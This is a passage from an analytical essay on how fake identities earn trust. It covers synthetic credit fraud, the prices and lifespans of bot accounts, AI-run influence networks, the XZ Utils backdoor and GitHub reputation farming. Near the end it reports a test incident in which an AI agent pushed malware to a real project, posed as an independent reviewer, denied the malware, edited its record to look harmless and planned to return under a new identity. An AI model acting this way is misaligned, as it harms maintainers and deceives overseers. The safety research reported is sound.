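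Lenders lost $200 million, or about $29,000 per identity and $8,000 per card. The ring spent "millions of dollars" on maintaining addresses and checking the identities' credit reports. If that was $10 million, upkeep cost about $1,400 per identity. The ring did not keep everything that the lenders lost. Investigators who examined 169 bank accounts traced only $60 million in proceeds, but that is still about $8,600 per identity, six times the assumed upkeep. Wages, bribes and the jewellers' share would reduce the margin by an unknown amount.

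This ring defeated history-based trust in American credit without any help from AI, by the standard that one operation profits from many trusted identities despite losses to detection. Closures did not ruin it, partly because the processors were closing card terminals and not the borrowers' credit files. An investigation that had already lasted more than 18 months by the first mass arrests brought the ring down. *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, reports that one leader, Tahir Lodhi, received 80 months in prison. Another defendant received six months. The cultivation condition leaves out prison, which is a serious omission for people who have to collect cards and launder cash in person.

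### How much fraud is there now?

The best-known estimates are now ten years old. Auriemma Group, a consultancy, estimated that synthetic identities cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016, or up to 20% of all credit losses, and that lenders wrote off an average of more than $15,000 per case. These figures imply nearly 400,000 cases that year. The Federal Reserve repeated the estimates but warned that the industry had no consistent way to identify synthetic borrowers and that lenders often did not investigate why a debt had gone bad.

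More recent figures seem to contradict one another. TransUnion estimates exposure, which it defines as the total credit available to synthetic identities on American auto loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans. In September 2025 it estimated that exposure was more than $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, according to Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025). Its 2026 report gives $3.1 billion for the same date and $2.6 billion for the end of 2025. By the later figures, exposure fell about 16% in 2025 after three years of growth, although the revision to the 2024 figure was two-fifths as large as that fall. TransUnion suggests that fraudsters may be moving to less prepared industries, such as telecommunications, education and healthcare.

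Mitek, which sells identity verification, and the research firm Datos Insights estimate that synthetic identities caused about $2.94 billion in actual losses on unsecured American credit in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020. They also say that this kind of fraud is growing by roughly 16% a year, but their loss figures grew by only about 10% a year. The same research projects losses of just over $3.1 billion for 2026, as CFO Dive reports, a rise of only 5% or 6%. The 16% therefore can't describe these losses, though it may describe attempts or new identities.

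Exposure can fall while losses rise. If Sam has a card with a $20,000 limit and owes nothing, he adds $20,000 to exposure and nothing to losses. If he then busts out, the lender loses $20,000 and closes the card, so his exposure drops to zero. A wave of bust-outs could therefore produce both TransUnion's decline and Mitek's increase. The two estimates also cover different loans, since Mitek's excludes auto loans and other secured credit. Comparing Auriemma's $6 billion for 2016 with Mitek's $1.8 billion for 2020 would be just as misleading, because the apparent drop may come entirely from different methods and definitions.

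LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) announced an "eight-fold global increase" in synthetic identity fraud, measured as a share of the frauds its clients reported. According to its article *The Synthetic Identity Problem Is Getting Harder to Ignore*, that share rose from 1.4% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. It could have risen because there were more cases, because other kinds of fraud declined, or because clients changed how they label cases.

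Labelling and coverage probably affect these figures. In its full report, *Evolving Threats Beneath The Surface* (2026), LexisNexis Risk Solutions says that online shops and gambling companies began to report synthetic identities widely in 2025. Of the three industries outside finance, only communications and media had done so the previous year. Synthetic identities accounted for 48.3% of reported fraud in Latin America, where regulated gambling had grown rapidly. A gambler who invents people to collect sign-up bonuses commits fraud but doesn't need to spend years building a credit score. Meanwhile, the rate of human-initiated attacks on financial services fell by 23%.

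SentiLink, another detection company, estimates the share of applications for new accounts that come from synthetic identities, which is the closest of the four measures to a count of attempts. Its estimate for the first half of 2025 was 0.87%. *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 2H 2025?* (Custer, 2026) reports a share of 0.58% for the second half, compared with 5.61% for identity theft. *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (SentiLink, 2026) reports that the share in the first half of 2026 was lower than a year earlier but within its usual range of 0.5% to 0.9%.

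| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransUnion | Credit available to synthetic identities on four types of US loan | $3.1 billion, end of 2024 | $2.6 billion, end of 2025 |
| Mitek and Datos | Losses on US unsecured credit | $1.8 billion, 2020 | $2.94 billion, 2025 |
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions | Share of fraud reported by clients worldwide | 1.4%, 2024 | 11%, 2025 |
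| SentiLink | Estimated share of account applications | 0.87%, first half of 2025 | 0.58%, second half of 2025 |

All four companies sell fraud detection, and the Federal Reserve's figures come largely from similar firms. Their data may be the best available, but these firms benefit when lenders are worried. TransUnion published its 16% fall under a heading about "persistently high" exposure. The declines that TransUnion and SentiLink report therefore deserve somewhat more weight than equally large increases would.

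These figures don't prove that the problem is shrinking. SentiLink uses the outcomes of past accounts to estimate the probability that each application is fraudulent, and Custer notes that lenders often write off a debt months or years after the application. The measured rate would also fall if fraudsters learned to make synthetic identities that SentiLink's models could not recognise. Still, anyone who believes that AI has already caused an explosion of fake borrowers has to explain why the application data don't show one.

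### What has AI changed so far?

AI has most clearly changed the start of the process. In *What Is Real?*, the Federal Reserve explains that criminals can use generative AI to produce identity documents and utility bills, fill in applications to many banks at once, and create faces and videos for remote identity checks. A forger once had to make each document separately, but one person can now make thousands with these tools. In the cultivation condition, this reduces c0, the cost of setting up an identity.

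The evidence on volume is weaker. LexisNexis Risk Solutions counted 59% more automated attacks in 2025 than in 2024, including scripts that imitated the curved mouse movements of a person registering an account. But automated attacks are much older than language models, and the company had no specific evidence linking the year's largest waves to any particular AI agent. In the survey by Mitek and Datos, 40% of financial institutions reported more attacks tied to AI. That figure reflects the judgement of fraud executives, who may be unable to tell reliably whether an applicant used AI.

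TransUnion goes further and says that one person with AI-generated identities and a form-filling agent can now do the work of a ring of ten. This is plausible for loan applications, but TransUnion gives no example. Its press release, *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026), makes the weaker claim that generative AI has "likely" increased the scale and sophistication of crime.

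Claims about cultivation have much less support. The Federal Reserve also says, without giving data or cases, that criminals use AI to make transactions that mature an account, imitate normal spending and learn which behaviour triggers an alert. The same article cites an eightfold increase in synthetic identity fraud, but it appears to have taken a change in share reported by LexisNexis and presented it as growth in the crime. PYMNTS's *AI Fraudsters Are Building the Perfect Fake Borrower* (2026) describes borrowers with AI-generated financial behaviour who disappear once a lender has paid out, but such a scheme could take only weeks. LexisNexis Risk Solutions interprets the rise in synthetic fraud as a shift from short-term opportunism to long-term goals, although its figures do not measure how long criminals waited.

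Evidence of AI agents maintaining fake borrowers for years could hardly exist yet. An identity that was three years old at the end of 2025 would have been created at the end of 2022, when AI agents were too unreliable to manage a borrower's affairs. LexisNexis identified fewer than 1,000 transactions by AI shopping agents in January 2025. Such traffic grew quickly during the year but remained tiny compared with the 116 billion transactions that the company analysed. Any large group of fake borrowers that agents have cultivated since 2025 may still be sleepers.

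AI may also save less on maintaining a fake borrower than on maintaining other false identities. Sam needs a few purchases a month, money to pay for them and a postal address, but he doesn't have to hold conversations or write code. Ordinary software has long been able to schedule payments. The New Jersey ring's known spending on upkeep went on addresses and credit reports, which a language model doesn't make cheaper. An agent could do much of the clerical work of tracking 7,000 fake people and their 25,000 cards, but the ring was probably profitable enough to pay for that already. The larger effect of AI may be to let people without a ring's staff and contacts attempt the same fraud.

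## How long do fake online accounts last, and what do old ones cost?

Lenders rarely learn what a fake borrower cost to create. More public data exists on fake accounts on websites, because sellers advertise prices for them and researchers can check which ones still exist months later. These prices and counts give rough values for the cost of starting an identity and the closure rate, two terms of the cultivation condition whose values have so far been assumed.

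### The price of a new account

Most online platforms ask a new user for a phone number and text a code to it. An operator who wants thousands of accounts can buy these verifications from sellers who run large banks of SIM cards. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, built an index of the daily price of a verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The index uses prices from four vendors at a time, chosen from the ten with the most web traffic among the 17 they identified.

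Verifying a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, which the researchers attribute to SIM card prices and photo ID rules. Prices also varied by platform, with worldwide averages of about $0.10 for X or Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

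When the researchers tried to open fake American Facebook accounts, verification succeeded only 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another, largely because of the kind of phone number each supplied. If buyers have to pay for failed attempts, verification at 26 cents a try costs about $1.24 per working account with the first provider and less than 30 cents with the second.

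The team also examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram verifications and 15% for WhatsApp verifications, but showed no link to elections for Facebook and Instagram. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator needs local ones. On Facebook, most readers wouldn't notice that an account commenting on an American election was registered in Russia. The researchers infer that influence operations were buying the verifications. If so, these buyers weren't building up account histories, because an account set up a few weeks before an election has almost no past.

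These prices cover only the verification needed to register an account, and history-based trust depends on what happens afterward. At the average American price, $2,600 buys verifications for 10,000 new accounts, none of which has any history. Dek and colleagues argue that SIM card regulation could discourage manipulation. It would probably hinder operators who use disposable accounts, but it would do less against those who maintain accounts for years. Three years of upkeep at 50 cents a month costs $18, so even the Japanese price would add only about a quarter to the cost of an account that survives that long.

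### What buyers pay for age and verification

Established accounts cost far more than new ones. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found median advertised prices of $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. The X price is about 170 times the cost of a verification, and the Instagram price nearly 3,000 times.

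Most of the price difference on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube probably comes from followers rather than age. Where sellers gave a follower count, the median was about 27,000 on Instagram and 21,000 on TikTok. Buyers of these accounts get an audience, and would presumably pay much less for equally old accounts with no followers.

Asking prices also exaggerate what people pay. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts repurposed for deception and profit, counted 25,404 listings for accounts of all kinds on one marketplace, with a combined asking price of $366.7 million. The average was about $14,400, inflated by 16 listings at more than $1 million each. The study found disclosed amounts for only 1,590 sales, which totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Many other sales happen in private, so nobody knows the true average sale price.

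Email accounts show more clearly whether age itself has value, because they have no followers. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The Dark Web Has Become a Shockingly Comprehensive Fraud Resource*, based on a study the company commissioned in 2025, lists aged email accounts as higher-value goods because they pass fraud controls more easily, but it gives no prices. Criminals would have no reason to prefer an old address if the companies checking it ignored its age, so this is good evidence that criminals already buy accounts for the trust their history earns.

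The price of verification is clearer. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security* reports on a study of 25 dark web markets and forums by AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering firm. An identity pack contains a scan of an identity document, a matching selfie and personal data, some of it stolen and some fabricated. American packs typically sell for $45 to $100, British ones for $30 to $35, and Australian, Russian or French ones for $20 to $30. An already verified account at a cryptocurrency company sells for $200 to $400. Complete synthetic identities start at about $200, according to *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

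### What a premium reveals about difficulty

AMLTRIX interprets the gap between a $30 pack and a $300 verified account as a sign that criminals often fail when they try to pass biometric checks themselves. That is plausible, but the same prices also imply a minimum success rate. A seller who pays $30 per pack and receives $300 per verified account breaks even at ten packs per success, so at least one attempt in ten must work unless sellers are losing money. The real rate could be much higher, since the $270 difference also has to cover the seller's time, risk of arrest and profit. A seller who steals packs instead of buying them could afford more failures.

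The same reasoning applies to age. Suppose a $17 account on X is a year old, and 5% of accounts like it are closed each month. About 54% survive the year, and the seller has to cover the cost of the closed accounts by selling the survivors. If the seller at least breaks even, upkeep can't have cost more than about $1 a month per account. That is too little to pay for much human attention, at least for accounts of this kind.

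A convincing three-year persona may cost more than $17, because that price may cover only registering an account and leaving it idle while it ages. Some sellers may have stolen the accounts, and others may be ordinary users who lost interest in theirs. In both cases, the original user supplied the history for free. Cheap old accounts are therefore strong evidence against relying on age alone, but much weaker evidence against systems that examine what an account did.

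Demand also affects prices. WhatsApp verifications get more expensive before elections, although there is no sign that registering an account gets harder. A verified crypto account may be expensive because its buyer can launder a large sum through it. Some very high prices are fictitious. According to AMLTRIX, dark web listings for Irish or British passports at more than $2,500 are often scams aimed at other criminals.

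Criminals' complaints may be more informative than their prices. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The Dark Web Revealed* (2026) lists account activity among the controls that fraudsters find most troublesome, along with live facial checks, phone and email analysis, and device fingerprinting. LexisNexis has an interest in saying that fraud controls work, but its list is consistent with the prices, which suggest that sellers can supply an old account more easily than one with a suitable record of activity.

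### How long fake accounts survive

Researchers who create fake accounts themselves know how many they started with, which makes their survival figures easier to interpret. *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014) ran 120 automated accounts that posted messages and followed other users. Twitter suspended 31% of them within a month. If that rate had continued, about one account in 86 would have survived a year. But Twitter mainly suspended accounts created later in the experiment, probably because it had become suspicious of repeated registrations from the same block of internet addresses. Because those suspensions were linked, they are weak evidence of the risk to an account with no visible connection to the others.

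In another experiment, described in *The Rise of Social Botnets* (2016), Twitter suspended none of the bots. The researchers explained that the bots had done nothing likely to trigger a suspension, such as spamming. A sleeper account's closure rate may be closer to zero than to the rate for spammers.

Most studies begin with bots that somebody has already found. *Its All in a Name* (2018) followed Twitter accounts whose names were random strings, which made them very conspicuous. Over roughly eight months, Twitter suspended about 15% of them, or 2% a month. Their median age was 224 days, compared with 1,248 days for ordinary active accounts, and their median number of posts was 54.

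*Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018) looked at about 1,900 accounts promoting a technical-support scam on five social networks. Six months after data collection ended, 69% of the accounts had never been suspended. About 35% of the suspended accounts lasted less than a day after their first post. The average for suspended accounts was 33 days, and the longest was 158. An account that survived its first few months was apparently fairly safe, even though it was openly advertising a scam.

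*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) found that about 60% of the bots it studied still existed in February 2023, whether they had taken part in one attack or more than 20. The researchers suspected that Twitter was purging bots in bulk at certain times, regardless of how active each had been. A low average closure rate can hide the risk that many accounts will be closed at once.

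Operators also learn to keep their bots alive longer. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (2016) tracked one network of Twitter bots for 35 weeks. In the first 13 weeks, the operators seemed to be experimenting, and 43 short-lived bots had a median lifespan of two weeks. After week 14, the median rose to 28 weeks. Some bots may have lasted much longer, since the tracking ended after 35 weeks.

A bot may become inactive for reasons unrelated to detection. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) studied accounts from a black market for retweets. In one dataset, 94% of the accounts were active between March and August 2017, and the researchers suspected that Twitter then restricted them without suspending them. In another, they couldn't tell whether suspension had stopped the bots or whether the bots were already inactive when Twitter suspended them.

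Survival studies leave out fake accounts that nobody recognised, which may well be the longest-lived, so they may underestimate how long fake accounts last. Studies that sample the bots active on a particular day also have the opposite bias, because they miss most of the short-lived ones. If half of all bots lasted a week and the other half a year, about 98% of those active on any given day would be long-lived.

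All these bots also predate capable AI agents. Some only reposted messages or advertised a phone number, so we can't infer from their survival how long an invented person could keep up conversations with strangers.

### Thirty-four accounts on Reddit

In the University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView, Reddit shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts within the first two weeks, as Ho reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The other 13 were still active when the forum's moderators exposed the experiment in April 2025.

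The operators lost 62% of their accounts almost immediately and apparently none over the following three and a half months. The 13 survivors are too few to give a reliable closure rate. If the true rate had been 6% a month, there would still have been about a 6% chance of losing none of them in that time. The experiment is therefore compatible with a monthly rate of 6%, at which 11% of accounts would survive for three years, and with a rate of 1%, at which 70% would.

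Early losses are cheap, however. Suppose an operator starts 100 accounts at 26 cents each and pays 50 cents a month to maintain each one. In the first month, 62 disappear. The other 38 are then closed at a rate of 2% a month, like the bots with random names, which leaves about 18 after three years. The total cost is around $550, or $30 per surviving account, and the 62 early failures account for less than a tenth of it. If a platform catches most fakes in the first month but few afterwards, fewer accounts reach old age, but those that do are still cheap to produce.

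The Zurich accounts earned standing quickly. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, or nearly 300 per account even counting the shadowbanned ones. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. In the draft, 9% to 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on how the researchers had set up the models, compared with 3% of human replies. Likes and karma are different, but these results suggest that the accounts could have earned the 20 likes Discourse requires of a "regular" without much trouble.

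Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and another model chose the best, but a researcher reviewed every comment before it appeared. The surviving accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, or roughly one per account. A person could easily have posted that often, although few people could have written so persuasively on so many subjects.

The accounts made little use of their own history. According to the draft, the models received the post they were answering and, in one version of the experiment, a profile of the person who wrote it. The draft mentions no record of what the account itself had previously claimed to be. The 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts hardly ever had to continue a conversation. They relied instead on claims made within each comment. Jaidka and Ahmed found appeals to personal experience in 65% of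 comments and to formal credentials in only 4%. Readers who believed a supposed trauma counsellor were trusting the comment's own claim, and apparently seldom checked the account's past.

The researchers say that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Reddit's software caught most of the accounts, but the experiment came to light only because the researchers told the moderators about it on March 17, 2025, after the study had ended. The moderators told the community on April 26 in a post preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The post listed the 13 active accounts, which Reddit then suspended. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

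### Networks of invented people

Outside universities, most of what we know about AI-run personas comes from the companies whose models the operators used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator set the political aims and created the personas, but used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, and to write its replies.

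This network did try to build a history. The Hacker News (2025) reports that its operators kept structured records of each persona's attributes and past interactions, and favoured persistence over going viral. They also told the accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though no post went viral. Anthropic does not say in its summary how long the personas had existed or whether people trusted them more over time, so the case shows that the method has been used but not whether it worked.

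Banning an operator from one AI model doesn't necessarily end the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the same network to an operator the company had banned in 2024. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes that operator's earlier work, which included comments on X and Facebook praising Azerbaijan. "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI also exposed in 2024, reappeared in OpenAI's October 2025 report. These operators lasted for a year or more, but their individual personas may not have, because a long-running campaign can keep replacing its accounts.

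Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity by larger networks that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. An Istanbul technology company had used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake X accounts. The operators put each account through a "warm-up" period to make it appear real before deploying it. This is a simple form of cultivation, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the warm-up lasted. The operators' dashboards recorded millions of views and likes, but Anthropic could not verify them, and they may have come from fake accounts.

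Another network shows that an operator may be content with new accounts. A French advertising agency ran about 70 invented news sites and more than 250 accounts that commented on X, most of them created in June and July 2025. On September 11, when most of the accounts were two or three months old, the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, which revealed the coordination. The network published at least 8,913 articles, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people.

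Anthropic says that most of the content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement, and that it stopped several operations before they could find an audience. State broadcasters, which already had listeners, reached the widest real audiences. But Anthropic sees an operation while people are preparing it and can't see it once the accounts go live, so its cases may overrepresent young networks relative to established ones.

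Some operators used a real person's history instead of building one for a fake identity. People linked to an Iranian opposition movement had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram messages by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. Any trust the contacts placed in the agent was trust the activist had earned. The agent kept long-term memory files and could continue producing content without someone directing each session, although a committee reviewed the work.

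Others faked the look of an established institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned accounts of Russian origin that were promoting a self-described community of experts based in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, says the operators first filled the institute with enough content to look legitimate, then used social media to send people to it. A large archive can suggest years of work to a visitor who doesn't check the dates.

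For some purposes, fake accounts don't need to be trusted. Chinese operators used thousands of them to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). In such a campaign, the number of complaints may matter more than how trusted the accounts are.

The closest thing to a stock of sleeper accounts in these reports belonged to a commercial surveillance company that was profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts and thought the company was stockpiling them for later use. The company had generated posts in four languages for personas on both sides of Iranian politics, perhaps to make them credible to future targets. But Anthropic banned the company's Claude account in June 2026, while the project was still a pilot, and did not conclude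 that anyone had used the accounts.

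## What happens when fake contributors earn standing in software projects and jobs?

Software projects usually want to see good work before they let a stranger change their code, and so do companies before they hire a remote programmer. Someone using a false name has to do that work too, often for people who can judge it. The best-documented attempt to earn trust this way began in 2021, when the work still required a skilled human.

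### Twenty-nine months at XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems depend on. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, largely alone and without pay. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch (a proposed change) to the project's mailing list, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). More patches followed, and Collin first accepted one in February 2022.

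That April, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that the project was neglecting Jia Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. The messages then became harsher. When Collin explained in June that health problems had limited what he could do for an unpaid hobby project, Ens answered that "the community desires more" and suggested he hand over one of the two versions. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

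Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in data breaches. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) counted eight newcomers to the mailing list during this stage, six of whom never posted outside it, but found no direct links between the accounts. It's hard to tell how much the pressure mattered. Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived, and he had good reason to want that, since he was overloaded and Jia Tan was helping.

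By 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could add code to the project directly, and by March 2023 at the latest was also publishing its releases. For more than a year after gaining this access, the identity was a sleeper that could have done great damage. In June 2023 a "Hans Jansen", who seems to have no other online presence, contributed a small speed improvement that the backdoor later needed. Przymus and Durieux think the improvement may have been a genuine contribution.

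In late February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. Several major versions of Linux load part of XZ Utils into the program that handles remote logins, so the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on those machines without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power. He investigated and alerted the Linux distributions on 28 March, 33 days after the first backdoored release. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most organisations run, and nobody is known to have used it.

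### What the record bought, and what it cost

Only eight of Jia Tan's code contributions were malicious, according to Przymus and Durieux. Most of the lines Jia Tan changed were documentation and translations, which drew little scrutiny and kept the account regularly active. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan used translation software, because the translations covered so many languages. But Jia Tan also reviewed fairly complicated code reasonably well.

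This record helped Jia Tan hide the backdoor. Jia Tan prepared the release packages, which contained a script that the backdoor needed. The script was not in the project's public code, where other developers would have been more likely to see it. Jia Tan also received bug reports, both through an address shared with Collin and from a Google service that searches for bugs automatically. When Red Hat's versions of Linux began to show errors caused by the backdoor, Jia Tan published a supposed fix that drew attention away from the cause, then repaired the backdoor the next day. A newcomer would have had much more trouble explaining those errors away.

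Jia Tan was also beginning to gain standing in other projects. Jia Tan asked Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new version, and on 20 March Collin proposed naming Jia Tan as a joint maintainer of the XZ code in Linux. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* finds no sign that Collin meant harm. He was updating references to himself as the only maintainer.

Nobody outside the operation knows how many hours it took. If Jia Tan was one programmer working half-time, and a full-time programmer costs $10,000 a month, the labour for this one identity cost $5,000 a month, or about $145,000 over 29 months. The monthly figure is 25 times the upkeep cost assumed earlier for a fake borrower run by a human. Secret access to a large share of the world's Linux servers could easily be worth that much to an intelligence service, and many people suspect that a state was responsible. Few ordinary criminals would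 risk so much money on one project for more than two years.

Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce the effort such attacks take. The attacks probably wouldn't be much faster. Progress depended on Collin's trust and spare time, and an agent that sent him ten times as many patches might only have annoyed him. The larger effect would be that one operator could target many projects at once. If each false contributor had a one in ten chance of eventually gaining the right to publish releases, 20 of them, each in a different, unrelated project, would have an 88% chance of at least one success, provided that exposing one didn't expose the others.

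Even a failed attack of this kind harms its victims. Collin had to review almost three years of changes to make sure nothing malicious remained, and GitHub, which hosted the code, suspended his account for several days along with Jia Tan's.

### Padded records on GitHub

Some people pad their records without planning an attack. GitHub shows visitors a feed of what each user has done, and in June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warned that some accounts were filling theirs with meaningless activity. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) explains that these accounts were "approving" changes that well-known projects had accepted more than a year earlier. The approvals had no effect on the projects, but they appeared in the accounts' feeds as approvals of changes to famous software.

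This practice is called reputation farming. OpenSSF had not seen it lead directly to an attack, and some of the spam on GitHub that year had more ordinary motives. In February, for example, job seekers had flooded a popular web framework with useless proposals. Some honest people also want an impressive feed, so a padded record is weak evidence of a planned attack. But the feed is a poor guide to experience, because it can list an unrequested endorsement beside months of real work.

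In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the security company Socket, received an email from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to help with PouchDB. As a credential, it cited at least six accepted contributions to OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. CSO (2026) reports that Kai Gritun's GitHub account was created on 1 February. By the middle of the month, it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 code repositories, and 22 projects had accepted a total of 23 changes.

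Some of the projects that accepted or were considering Kai Gritun's work are widely used, including a toolkit from the internet company Cloudflare. The contributions passed human review, and nobody reported anything malicious in them. But the GitHub profile didn't mention that Kai Gritun was an AI agent, and Lawson knew only because of the email. The profile also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, so the purpose may have been marketing. It is unclear how much a human directed the work.

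Jia Tan had waited more than three months for Collin to accept a first patch. Socket argued that an agent can now build the same kind of reputation in far less time, and that this could speed up attacks like the one on XZ Utils. The argument is only partly convincing, because Kai Gritun's record was spread thinly across many projects, with about one accepted change in each. Under the older Kubernetes rules, it would have needed months of work within Kubernetes just to become a reviewer. Jia Tan became dangerous only by gaining control over releases, and CSO mentions no project that offered Kai Gritun similar control.

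Still, the account gained useful credentials within days. A maintainer who sees accepted contributions to 22 projects may review the next proposal less carefully, even though the account made only one or two changes to each. An operator could also build a broad record first, then keep contributing to the small project whose maintainers seemed most grateful for help.

### Invented reviewers in a British security test

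Five months later, an AI agent invented supporters for its own code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It gave the models internet access and ran the tests 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations unconnected to the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

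In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistook a real GitHub project for part of the test. It proposed a bug fix that concealed malicious code, created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, and emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names. After an outsider publicly warned that the code was malware, Mythos 5 used the first account to deny it. It planned to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of its reasoning reproduced in Willison (2026). It then declared the code clean from the second account and used the first to thank the supposed reviewer for the independent verification.

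None of this worked, because the maintainer refused the code and the outsider who had raised the alarm had opened it in an isolated environment. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The episode lasted about 34.5 hours.

The second account supported the first much as Kumar and Ens had supported Jia Tan, and like them it had no history. But Kumar and Ens were pressing to promote someone who had been useful for six months. Here, one new account vouched for another, and the code they both defended was visibly suspicious. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent can invent and coordinate supporters, but we can learn little from it about whether an agent could earn a maintainer's trust over years.

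UK AISI also found that one agent had left public messages inviting other agents to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and followed the instructions. These accounts were only days old, but the same handover would work with older ones, because an account can keep its name and record while one agent after another runs it.

These results may not generalise far, because the institute had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks and the models weren't commercially available in that form. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that some instructions also wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which made the task very difficult or impossible to complete within the rules. In other runs, though, agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody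 had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them from doing so.

It is also unclear whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated websites. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was real and outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack even in conditions where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

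The same researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or less. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated. It and the newer Anthropic models might therefore behave differently in a real project.

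When Mythos 5 gave up, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. In one run it could not get a working email account or register on GitHub. Opus 5 more often stopped because the attack was out of bounds or harmful. Registration checks can therefore be a barrier to an agent working alone, although a human operator could give it accounts to start with.

Someone committing deliberate fraud can ask a model to invent supporters, so it hardly matters whether the model would do so on its own initiative. The operator needs only a model that is capable of the task and will comply. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she worries more about people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause harm.

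### North Korea's remote workers

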